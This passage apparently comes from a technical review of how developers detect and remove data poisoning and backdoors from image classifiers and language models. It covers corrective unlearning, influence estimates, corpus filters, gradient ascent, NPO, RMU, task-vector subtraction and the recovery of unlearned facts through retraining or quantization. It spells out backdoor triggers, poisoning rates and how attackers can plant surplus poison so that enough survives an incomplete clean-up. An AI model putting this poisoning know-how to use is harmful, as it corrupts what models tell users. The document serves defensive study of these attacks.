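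Freezing most of the model works only if the bad data never affected the frozen part. A falsehood learned in pretraining affects the whole network, so developers would have to add noise to billions of weights. Koloskova and colleagues say their method becomes harder to apply as the number of parameters grows.

### When most of the poison is gone and the damage remains

These guarantees cover only the examples on the developers' list. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the list is incomplete in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They corrupted some of the training data of image classifiers, treated between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images as found, and retrained the classifiers from scratch without those images. Retraining took about 50 minutes on average, so computing time was not an obstacle.

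In one poisoning test, researchers turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 images, 1% of the data, and gave them all the same label. A classifier trained on this data assigns that label to any image with the white pixels. Retraining without the poisoned images they had found brought no improvement on such images when they had found less than 80% of the poison, and even finding 80% was not enough to correct the errors. Retraining also failed on scans of lymph nodes until they had found most of the poisoned scans.

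Removing 80% of 500 poisoned images leaves 100. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images, so as many poisoned images remained as in an attack that worked by itself.

Their other test swapped labels between two similar categories, such as cats and dogs, giving half the images in each the other's label. Here retraining helped steadily as they found more of the wrong labels.

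The counting argument for learned falsehoods explains this difference well. Half of the cat images had the right label, so each wrong label the researchers removed increased the share of correct ones. After they removed 80% of the wrong labels, only about 17% of the cat images would still be labelled as dogs. But no clean image paired the white pixels with a different label, so every image with those pixels had the same label whether 500 poisoned images remained or 100.

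The same reasoning suggests that an incomplete clean-up would weaken a falsehood in a language model if the training data also contained the truth. In the earlier example of a company's home town, 250 false sentences competed with 50 true ones, and the ideal probability of the false answer was 0.83. If the developers found and removed 80% of the false sentences, it would fall to 0.5, and if they removed 95%, to 0.2. A backdoor has no such competition, so the model would still learn it if enough poisoned examples remained. An attacker can plant more examples than the backdoor needs, so enough may remain after an incomplete clean-up.

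Goel and colleagues did not test language models, and they made the task easier by assuming that the corrupted images they had identified were a random sample of all the corrupted ones. Developers can get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the corpus, but if only 250 documents among hundreds of millions are bad, the part they inspect will probably contain none of them. Developers are more likely to hear of a few bad pages from a journalist or an angry user, and those pages may all come from one website and look different from the rest of the campaign.

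Some approximate methods try to remove the effect of poisoned examples that nobody has found. In the same experiments, one such method, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the known poison, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. It failed completely on the swapped labels, and in the poisoning tests it lowered accuracy on other images by 3 to 9 points. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports success with 10% of the corrupted data. These results at least show that a method can do better than retraining when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete.

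### Tracing an answer back to its documents

If a model gives a known false answer, developers can try to work backwards to the documents responsible. The direct way is to train the model again without a document and see whether the answer changes. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a score of this kind for a training example with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

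A memorization score compares the predictions of models that trained on an example with those of models that didn't. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" gets a high score, because a model is unlikely to call it a chair unless it trained on that label. Researchers have found that mislabelled examples tend to score high, so the score can help find isolated errors.

Measuring the effect of removing a single document would be much less useful against a campaign. Removing one of the 250 false sentences about the home town lowers the ideal probability of the false answer from 83.33% to 83.28%, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Each document looks harmless because the other 249 still train the model to give the false answer.

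Training a large model once for every document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Influence functions use the same calculation as Guo and colleagues' removal method. If $m$ is the score of the false answer minus the score of the true one, removing document $i$ changes it by about

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i ,$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that document. A large negative number marks a document that supports the falsehood. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that these calculations are expensive, and that it isn't obvious how to apply them to complex networks. For a language model the Hessian is far too large to compute, so any practical version has to replace it with something simpler.

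Adding up such estimates can also badly understate the effect of a group of documents. In the home-town example, each of the 250 false sentences accounts for about 0.056 percentage points at the margin, for a total of 14 points, but removing all 250 would lower the probability by 83 points. The estimates may still rank the documents correctly even when their total is wrong, which is enough to give human reviewers somewhere to start.

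Attribution also requires someone to notice a bad answer to trace, which is likely if the model names the wrong capital city but unlikely if the poisoned data planted a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Filters and detectors

Developers can also search the corpus before the model gives a bad answer. The simplest filters match strings or web addresses, as when TildeOpen's developers left out the Pravda network's domains. These filters are exact and take little compute, but they find only strings and addresses that somebody has already listed, so they can miss a story that many writers have retold in different words.

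Quality filters check whether a page is well-formed, readable text. They would probably catch the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used to teach a model to produce gibberish. But nothing in the form of a fluent article reveals that one date is wrong, and the altered articles that Peng and colleagues used were accurate in every other detail.

A trained detector could look for subtler signs of poisoning. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 100,000 clean documents and 238 poisoned ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 420 documents to find each poisoned one. The developers could instead discard everything flagged. They would lose only 0.1% of the corpus, which would do little harm unless the false alarms fell mainly on one subject. If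 the detector discarded the few accurate pages about an obscure company, for example, the false pages it missed would have more influence on what the model learned about that company.

About 12 poisoned documents would remain, fewer than any number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. But if the attacker had planted 5,000, the same detector would leave 250. A developer therefore can't judge whether the corpus is safe from the detector's success rate alone.

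Running a detector over the whole corpus takes little compute compared with training. Running a model over text takes about a third as much arithmetic per parameter as training it, so a detector with 700 million parameters would add about 3% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. It is much harder to know whether the detector really catches 95% of the poison, because developers can measure its accuracy only on poison they already have. Goel and colleagues draw on learning theory to argue that finding the rest of a corrupted set may be impossible when the known part is small, each example is complex and the corruption is hard to detect. An attacker can aim for these conditions.

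Detection works better when the developers know in advance what is true. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph of medical relationships to check a model's output, and the same graph could in principle check training documents. It would miss falsehoods about anything it doesn't cover, and such databases are most likely to leave out obscure subjects, where the fewest accurate documents contradict a falsehood.

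### An error that each new model learns again

Snoswell and colleagues found the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in both GPT-3 and the later GPT-4o, which makes it a natural experiment in retraining without cleaning the data. OpenAI presumably did not build GPT-4o from GPT-3's weights, so the newer model probably learned the phrase afresh.

Retraining a model repeatedly cannot remove an error like this if the poisoned examples stay in the training data. Removing only some of them might also change little because, as with the white pixels, few clean examples contain the phrase and counteract the poisoned ones that remain.

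In other ways this is about the easiest case a developer could hope for. The error is a fixed three-word phrase, so a text search can find it in any corpus. But deleting every page that contains it would also delete articles explaining that the technique doesn't exist, along with two genuine papers from the 1950s. It would be better to repair the scans and keep the explanations that state the facts plainly. Someone has to spend time doing this for each error, in every copy of the text that future models might use. The phrase has also spread to newer scientific papers, which will be in future corpora even if somebody corrects the original scans.

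## Approximate unlearning tested on poisoned models

A developer who has found poisoned documents but can't afford to retrain the model can try approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights. These methods use a small fraction of the computation that retraining takes, but usually come without proof that the result is close to a retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed unlearning methods published for language models up to the middle of 2026 and found none that matched retraining.

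### How the methods change a model

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Training lowers the loss on each example, so gradient ascent raises the loss on the poisoned examples again. If $L_S$ is the average loss on the forget set $S$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step changes the weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_S(\theta).$$

The gradient $p_i - y_i$ from the discussion of learned falsehoods shows that ascent pushes a false token's score down harder as the token's probability falls. The strength of the push is 0.10 when the probability is 0.90, and 0.99 when it is 0.01. Ascent also never stops by itself, because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, and running it too long damages the rest of what the model knows.

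Many methods therefore combine ascent with ordinary training on data the developer wants to keep. They minimise

$$\gamma L_{\text{keep}} - (1-\gamma)L_S ,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A high value protects the model's other abilities but removes the poison more slowly.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Let $r$ be the model's current probability for an unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

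$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

and its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, it is still 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely, but only 0.02 when the ratio reaches $10^{-20}$. Long answers reach such ratios quickly, because 20 tokens that are each ten times less likely are enough. The pressure then fades away instead of growing.

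Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer instead of on the answer. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2 ,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $h_0$ is the state in the original model. When the model reads text like the forget set, its later layers receive something close to noise, while other text should pass through unchanged. Researchers designed RMU for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, where an incoherent answer is acceptable. Applied to articles about a company with the wrong home town, it might scramble everything the model knows about the company.

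Task-vector subtraction starts by making the problem worse. The developer fine-tunes the poisoned model on more poison, records how the weights changed, and moves the original weights the other way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\tau .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. For a very short round of fine-tuning, the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent. Over a longer round, the fine-tuning updates shrink as the loss on the poison approaches zero, whereas gradient ascent updates grow.

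The true answer doesn't appear in any of these formulas, except where the retained data happen to contain it.

### When a suppressed falsehood becomes a guess

Suppose a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.90, the true answer 0.05, and all other answers together 0.05. If an unlearning method lowers the false answer to 0.01 and the rest keep their relative proportions, the true answer rises to 0.495, and so does the combined probability of the other answers.

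The model is now wrong about half the time instead of 95% of the time, but it is guessing where it used to state a falsehood confidently. Removing a learned falsehood without correcting it can therefore leave a hallucination in its place. If the other answers all mean the same thing, semantic entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.74 nats, and a detector that missed the original error has a better chance of catching the new one. More unlearning will not fix the guessing. Shankar and colleagues point out that unlearning suits hallucinations poorly because there is no particular training example to remove. The developer would have to supply the correct answer or teach the model to abstain.

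Gradient ascent shares out the probability less evenly, because it raises the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. This favours whichever answer is in second place. Suppose the truth has a probability of 0.05 and five other answers have 0.01 each. If the scores could move freely, the truth would be at about 0.94 when the false answer had fallen to 0.01. If one of the wrong answers had started at 0.05 and the truth at 0.01, that wrong answer would end up at 0.94. Scores in a real model can't move freely because they share weights, but the same method evidently could correct one fact and, for another, replace the old error with a new one.

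After gradient ascent on a text classifier with a backdoor, the trigger may no longer produce the attacker's label but produce a different wrong one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. A test that counts only the attacker's label would report success.

Their alternative is to insert the trigger into clean texts and train the model to make the same prediction with it as without it, while keeping its hidden states similar and its weights close to their starting values. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions) between the two sets of predictions is at most 0.02, the trigger can shift the probability of any label by at most 10 percentage points. They tested the method on models with 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, and report that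 it restored correct answers on triggered texts better than existing methods did.

The method requires that the developer know or reconstruct the trigger, and that the model behave well when the trigger is absent. It therefore can't correct a model trained to answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the error has no trigger to remove and the model never gives the correct answer for the method to copy.

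### Eight methods with all the poison identified

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) reports the most thorough test. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods and gave each one every poisoned example, so an incomplete forget set cannot explain the failures. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training or fine-tuning.

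| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retained data |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise in every update |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poison |
| NegGrad+ | Combines ascent on the poison with training on retained data |
| SCRUB | Moves predictions away from the original model's on the poison and keeps them close on retained data |
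| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers on retained data |
| EUk | Retrains only the last few layers from scratch |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poison than for other data |

They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, to judge whether 25,000 film reviews were positive or negative. They mounted four kinds of attack, though not all on both models:

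1. An indiscriminate attack alters training images so that the classifier makes more mistakes on everything.
2. A targeted attack makes small changes to training images so that the classifier mislabels one chosen photograph.
3. A backdoor attack ties a label to a word. The researchers flipped the labels of the 355 training reviews that contained "Disney".
4. A Gaussian attack adds random noise to training examples. It does no noticeable harm but leaves a trace that the researchers can measure.

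The indiscriminate attack was the easiest to undo. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on clean test images after unlearning with the full 10% budget. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2%.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Gradient descent | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CFk | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
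| EUk | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| NegGrad+ and gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Continuing to train on clean images closed between 80% and 87% of the gap. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but by their own figures it closed between half and three quarters of the gap. Changing only the last layers left the classifier worse than before. The two methods that scored 10% had destroyed the classifier, since random guessing among ten categories would score the same.

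The targeted and backdoor attacks were much harder to remove, and no method matched retraining. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but lowered accuracy on other images by well over ten percentage points. Gradient descent preserved accuracy but usually left the attack in place. The researchers suspect that retraining GPT-2's last layers from scratch ruined its ability to produce text at all. The targeted attack fooled the classifier on only about 30% of the photographs they chose, so unlearning could be tested only on those.

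SSD failed here, but in experiments by Goel and colleagues it removed a white-pixel backdoor even when they had identified only a tenth of the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being harder to remove. A patch of white pixels is a simple, uniform pattern, so a small group of weights may account for most of its effect. The altered images in a targeted attack share no such pattern.

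### Looking for traces with random noise

The Gaussian attack works as a test of whether a model still depends on particular examples:

1. Add a different random noise vector $\xi$ to each of a small share of the training inputs, and keep a record of the noise.
2. Train the model, then apply the unlearning method to the noisy examples.
3. For each one, take the original input without noise and compute $g$, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that input.
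4. Calculate how well the gradient lines up with the noise, where $\epsilon$ is the noise's standard deviation:

$$I = \frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If the model has no trace of the noise, the values of $I$ follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero. In one run with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after noisy gradient descent. Chance alone would typically move the mean of 750 values by about 0.04, so most of the trace remained.

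Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which checks whether the model's loss on an example is low enough to suggest it was trained on that example. Nearly all eight methods did well on this test. But at a strict threshold, the test could barely identify the training examples even before unlearning, so passing it was weak evidence that a method had worked. Before unlearning, the noise test identified 2.8% of the poisoned images with a 1% false-positive rate. The figure fell to 1.5% after noisy gradient descent and 1.8% after gradient ascent, but stayed at 2.8% after ordinary gradient descent. Gradient ascent also reduced the model's accuracy from about 90% to 62%.

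The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret because there was little trace of the noisy reviews to remove. Before any unlearning, the test detected only 11.9% of them at a threshold with 10% false alarms.

These traces matter most for privacy, because a company that has promised to delete a photograph should not leave evidence of it in the model. The noise never noticeably changed the model's behaviour, so its persistence doesn't show that a falsehood would persist. The failures on the targeted and backdoor attacks are stronger evidence about poisoned data, because the unwanted behaviour itself survived in those cases.

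### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so unlearning them takes more steps than the budget allows. They checked this on a simple classifier that used the features of a trained ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images and retraining changed the classifier's weights much more than removing 384 random clean images.

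They also suggest that poison moves the weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. To test this, they built an artificial regression problem with 10,000 examples and added 1,000 poisoned ones. The updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. When they instead removed ordinary examples that had shifted the weights by the same distance, the updates from clean data pointed partly in the direction needed. This may explain why further training on clean data fails to undo poison.

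Both explanations are plausible for gradient descent and for the methods that adjust only the last layers, none of which use the poisoned examples. They explain less about gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which failed even though they do use the poisoned examples. The regression experiment also used an indiscriminate attack, a kind that gradient descent largely undid in the image classifier. Results from a linear model with 1,000 inputs may not hold in a deep network, and the researchers did not run the same check on one.

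### Forgetting examples that resemble the rest

Ascent has a further problem when the examples to forget resemble those to keep. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, using ordinary images instead of poisoned data. They trained 100 small classifiers without the forget set, applied unlearning to 100 others trained on it, and compared the two groups' predictions. Most runs of ascent, with or without training on retained data, either hardly changed the classifiers or broke them.

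A few runs appeared to succeed on a forget set of ten random images. The researchers could identify these runs only because they had retrained models for comparison. Without retrained models, a developer would not know which learning rate to choose or when to stop. In one of the better cases, forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

One reason is that ascent pushes the model to misclassify the forgotten examples, which a model retrained without them would not generally do. A classifier retrained without 1,000 random photographs of cats and dogs will still classify nearly all of them correctly, because it was trained on plenty of others. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the probability of the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differing from its general accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$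 is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 photographs and a difference of five percentage points, that is less than 1.4%.

In an extreme example, a model has a single weight $w$, every example contributes a loss of $e^{-w}$, and a small penalty of $0.005w^2$ keeps the weight from growing without limit. Training settles at $w = 3.39$. If the developer drops half the examples and retrains, the average loss is unchanged and so is the weight. If the developer instead minimizes the average loss on the retained half minus the average loss on the forgotten half, plus the penalty, the two losses cancel. Only the penalty is left, so the weight falls to zero and the model loses everything it learned from the retained examples.

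In a wider range of simple models, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the combination of ascent and descent moves away from the retrained solution starting with the first step, so stopping early doesn't help. They also built an example with 14 points in which the method settled on the wrong boundary between two classes. A model retrained without two of the points would have classified 11 of the remaining 12 correctly, while the unlearned model classified 10 correctly. More training on the retained points would not have moved the boundary, because the model was stuck at a local minimum of the loss.

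How far this applies to poison depends on the poisoned text. A backdoor document made mostly of random tokens has little in common with ordinary text, so raising the model's loss on it need not harm much else. The altered articles that Peng and colleagues used were accurate except for one detail. Gradient ascent on a whole article of this kind would penalise hundreds of correct words along with one wrong date. A developer could apply it to the date alone, but would first have to know which detail was false.

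Gradient ascent on the poison can fail because the poison is too similar to the clean data. Training on clean data can fail because the clean data is too unrelated to the poison, which moves the model in directions that clean data doesn't affect. These explanations seem contradictory, but they concern different methods.

### Subtracting a backdoor

In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) got much better results with task-vector subtraction. Their method, CUTS, does not need the original poisoned examples. The developer only has to know the type of corruption and make a small "proxy" set with the same defect.

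For backdoors, they used image classifiers built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images. They applied the same white-pixel attack as Goel and colleagues to 2%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The proxy set held 2% of the original images, which they had kept out of training and given the same white pixels. They fine-tuned the model on this set, then subtracted the smallest multiple of the resulting weight change that reduced the attack's success rate on the proxy set to 1%.

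Each method's score was its accuracy on clean images multiplied by the share of triggered images that the model did not assign the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for models trained only on clean data. Subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect, so CUTS depends on the direction of the change it subtracts. Fine-tuning on clean images also left the backdoor fully working.

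Potion, an earlier method for removing this kind of poison, averaged 54.5. It stopped the attack in every case. But on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the images poisoned, it also reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, which the attack's success rate alone would not have shown.

CUTS was less successful against wrong labels. With random or systematically swapped labels, it recovered an average of 69% of the lost accuracy in the CLIP models and 35% in networks trained from random weights. Mozafari and colleagues think the CLIP models did better because extensive earlier training keeps the effects of clean and corrupted data more separate in the weights. When correct labels are available, fine-tuning on them can work better than CUTS. On Clothing1M, a collection of shop photographs with real labelling errors, CUTS raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, whereas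 fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised it by 5.2.

The results for backdoors and wrong labels probably differ because every image with the white pixels teaches the network the same association, which a developer can reproduce with new examples. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so the network has to memorise each one. A widely repeated falsehood resembles a backdoor because all the false sentences agree. Perhaps a developer could write new articles that repeat it, fine-tune on them and subtract the result. But Mozafari and colleagues tested only image classifiers, where the rest of a triggered image usually still shows the correct label. Removing the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital would not by itself teach a model that the capital is Canberra.

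### Results on larger language models

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, tested unlearning on Llama-3-8B, which is more than twenty times the size of the GPT-2 model. They fine-tuned Llama on pairs of instructions and answers, about 10% of which contained a trigger phrase and a fluent but absurd reply, such as the claim that people can get Bitcoin only by telepathy.

Each unlearning method then received about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. The methods could change only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an otherwise frozen model. RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones, but gives each example its own weight. It estimates how strongly examples affect one another, and gives more weight to poisoned examples that have a large effect on other poisoned examples and little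 effect on clean text.

| Method | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| Training on the clean examples only | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| Ascent with training on clean examples | 25.3% | 38.4% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning again without the poison | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Training on a few clean examples had no useful effect, as expected if they never contain the trigger. Ascent worked far better here than in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even with only 5% of the poison identified. The poisoned replies had an unmistakable style that had little to do with the questions, which probably made them easier to separate from everything else. RapidUn also lowered the attack rate for related triggers left out of the unlearning data, from 46.2% to 9.6% in Llama.

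RapidUn did much worse on a larger set of 57,000 examples, where it lowered the attack success rate by 29.0 percentage points and repeating the fine-tuning lowered it by 96.7. The original rate must have been at least 96.7%, so at least two thirds of the attacks still worked after RapidUn. Zhao and colleagues call this competitive and stress that their method was 77 times as fast, taking 0.13 hours compared with 10. But almost any company can afford ten hours on one AI chip, and repeating the fine-tuning stopped nearly all the attacks. It is usually the better choice when the poison arrived during fine-tuning and the developer still has the data and a clean copy of the earlier model.

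*BackFlush* (2026) reports that adding new data to a model and then removing their effect also removes an older backdoor. Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they installed a second backdoor and then trained it away. *BackFlush* also reports that a version of its method based on gradient ascent removed backdoors but made the model less useful, while a version that rotates hidden states towards a new direction removed them without making it less useful.

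### False facts and models in service

The experiments don't show that unlearning works on large models and fails on small ones, because they differed in more than model size. The attack on GPT-2 tied a common word to a wrong label, while the attack on Llama made it produce science fiction. The experiments also differed in the methods used, the share of the poison identified and the weights that could be changed. Mistral-7B kept more of its backdoor than Llama-3-8B did, although the two are similar in size. Testing whether size matters would require putting the same poison into several sizes of one model and applying the same method to each.

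The evidence also covers backdoors much more thoroughly than false facts. Shankar and colleagues rank backdoors as the harmful content most resistant to unlearning, which may be true when the trigger is unknown. But the best results in these experiments came from backdoors whose trigger the researchers knew or had examples of. A known backdoor has clear boundaries, and the model's behaviour without the trigger shows what the repaired model should do.

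Removing a plain falsehood has to leave the model's other knowledge of the subject intact, and the right answer has to come from somewhere. The model can learn it from the retained data only if they cover the subject. In the example of the company's home town, 50 sentences in the whole corpus gave the true location, and a random sample of 120 clean documents would almost certainly contain none of them. NPO has done better than plain ascent at making models forget ordinary material. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a simplified version of NPO scored 0.48 for forgetting, compared with 0.13 for ascent, and it also kept more of the model's other abilities. But the aim in that test is for the model to know nothing about the authors, whereas a developer correcting a false home town wants the model to know the true one. A fair test would therefore measure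 how often the model gives the right answer as well as how often it avoids the false one.

Pawelczyk et al. and Zhao et al. poisoned their own language models through fine-tuning data, and redoing fine-tuning takes hours. Their work does not show that any developer has used unlearning to remove poisoned data from a public chatbot. Nor does it test unlearning on a falsehood that a large model learned during pretraining, where a cheaper substitute for retraining would be most useful. Pawelczyk et al. conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time". It makes sense for a developer with a deployed model to compare them with the alternatives already available. A developer who trains the model on the truth can check its output against the right answer, but gradient ascent without a correct answer as a target means finding out afterwards what the model outputs instead.

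## Whether unlearned content is gone or only suppressed

After any of these repairs, a model may stop giving a false answer but still store it. Suppose a model has learned the wrong home town for a company. Its earlier layers may turn the company's name into a hidden state that represents the false town, and its later layers may use that state to raise the town's score. If unlearning weakens only the second step, the answer changes but the association stays in the weights. Anything that strengthens that step again could bring the false answer back.

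Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of removal. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the content in response to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal associations behind the content are also weaker. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the content. For language models, there is usually no retrained model to compare with (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*), so researchers test for forgetting by trying to recover the unlearned content.

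### Ways of looking for what remains

The easiest way to test whether unlearned content remains is to ask for it differently. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods which change a model's weights rely on held-out questions to show what the model still knows, but these can miss knowledge that remains. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite an earlier case in which changing the format of the questions was enough to recover supposedly unlearned information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) adds a second round, in which the tester tells the model its answer was wrong or just asks it to reconsider. The experiments concern hazardous knowledge, but ordinary users also ask chatbots whether they are sure, and a suppressed falsehood might resurface then.

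Researchers can also train a probe on the model's hidden states. If the probe finds the old answer, some information about it has survived, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, although the right prompts can still extract the knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger raise the possibility that fine-tuning also changes how a model encodes a statement, so that their lens, which worked on the original model, can no longer detect it.

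The other two tests change the weights, either by retraining the model on related material or by storing the weights less precisely.

### Retraining on other facts

If somebody retrains an unlearned model on a fact and it then answers correctly, the retraining may simply have taught it the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on different facts:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all.
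2. Retrain the model on four fifths of them.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining on data that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions can only undo a general tendency to withhold such answers. If the model then gets them right, the information must still have been in its weights.

Their definition of removal is strict. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

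$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0 .$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text had said so, the weights after successful unlearning of the founding year should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They chose three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They unlearned each set in three ways: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on retained data. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the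 original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Luck can't explain this, because a model that guessed among four options would be right 25% of the time, which is a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scores 80%. In one test, even strengthening RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25% did not stop retraining from restoring high accuracy on the dates the model was supposed to have forgotten.

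Training on wrong answers is a form of data poisoning. The researchers wrote a text for each wrong option and trained the model on all of them, yet the right answers remained recoverable. False training data can apparently hide a fact without erasing it, so a poisoned model may still store the truth it learned earlier. But wrong answers that contradict one another are a weaker form of poisoning than thousands of documents that agree, and this method initially lowered the model's accuracy less than the other two did.

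Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have left little usable information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Still, the result suggests that the fine-tuning poison in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues might have been harder to remove if the models had learned it in pretraining.

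The retraining test can reveal hidden information but can't prove that none exists. To see how much it might miss, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid some people's birth years in a model. They trained the first half of the model's layers on these years, reaching 98% accuracy, and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. They also trained the model to keep other people's birth years, so that only the chosen ones would be hidden. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the rest. The test might still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

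### Compression can undo unlearning

Companies often compress a model before putting it into service, because a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware. The usual method is quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding as

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

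where $N$ is the number of bits for each weight and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values. In their example, the largest weight in a block is 200. With 4 bits the gap is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. With 8 bits the gap is about 1.6. If unlearning had moved a weight from 3 to 5, 8-bit rounding would preserve a difference, but 4-bit rounding would turn both values into zero and erase the change.

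Unlearning methods usually make only small changes to a model, to protect the rest of what it knows. Zhang and colleagues tested how compression affects unlearned models that had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that protected retained knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the content they were meant to forget before compression, and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compressing to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows how closely the models' output matched the original text or the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after 4-bit compression.

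| Model | Continuing passages from the novels | Answering questions about the news |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 63.9 → 54.4 |
| Retrained without the text | 14.3 → 13.6 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
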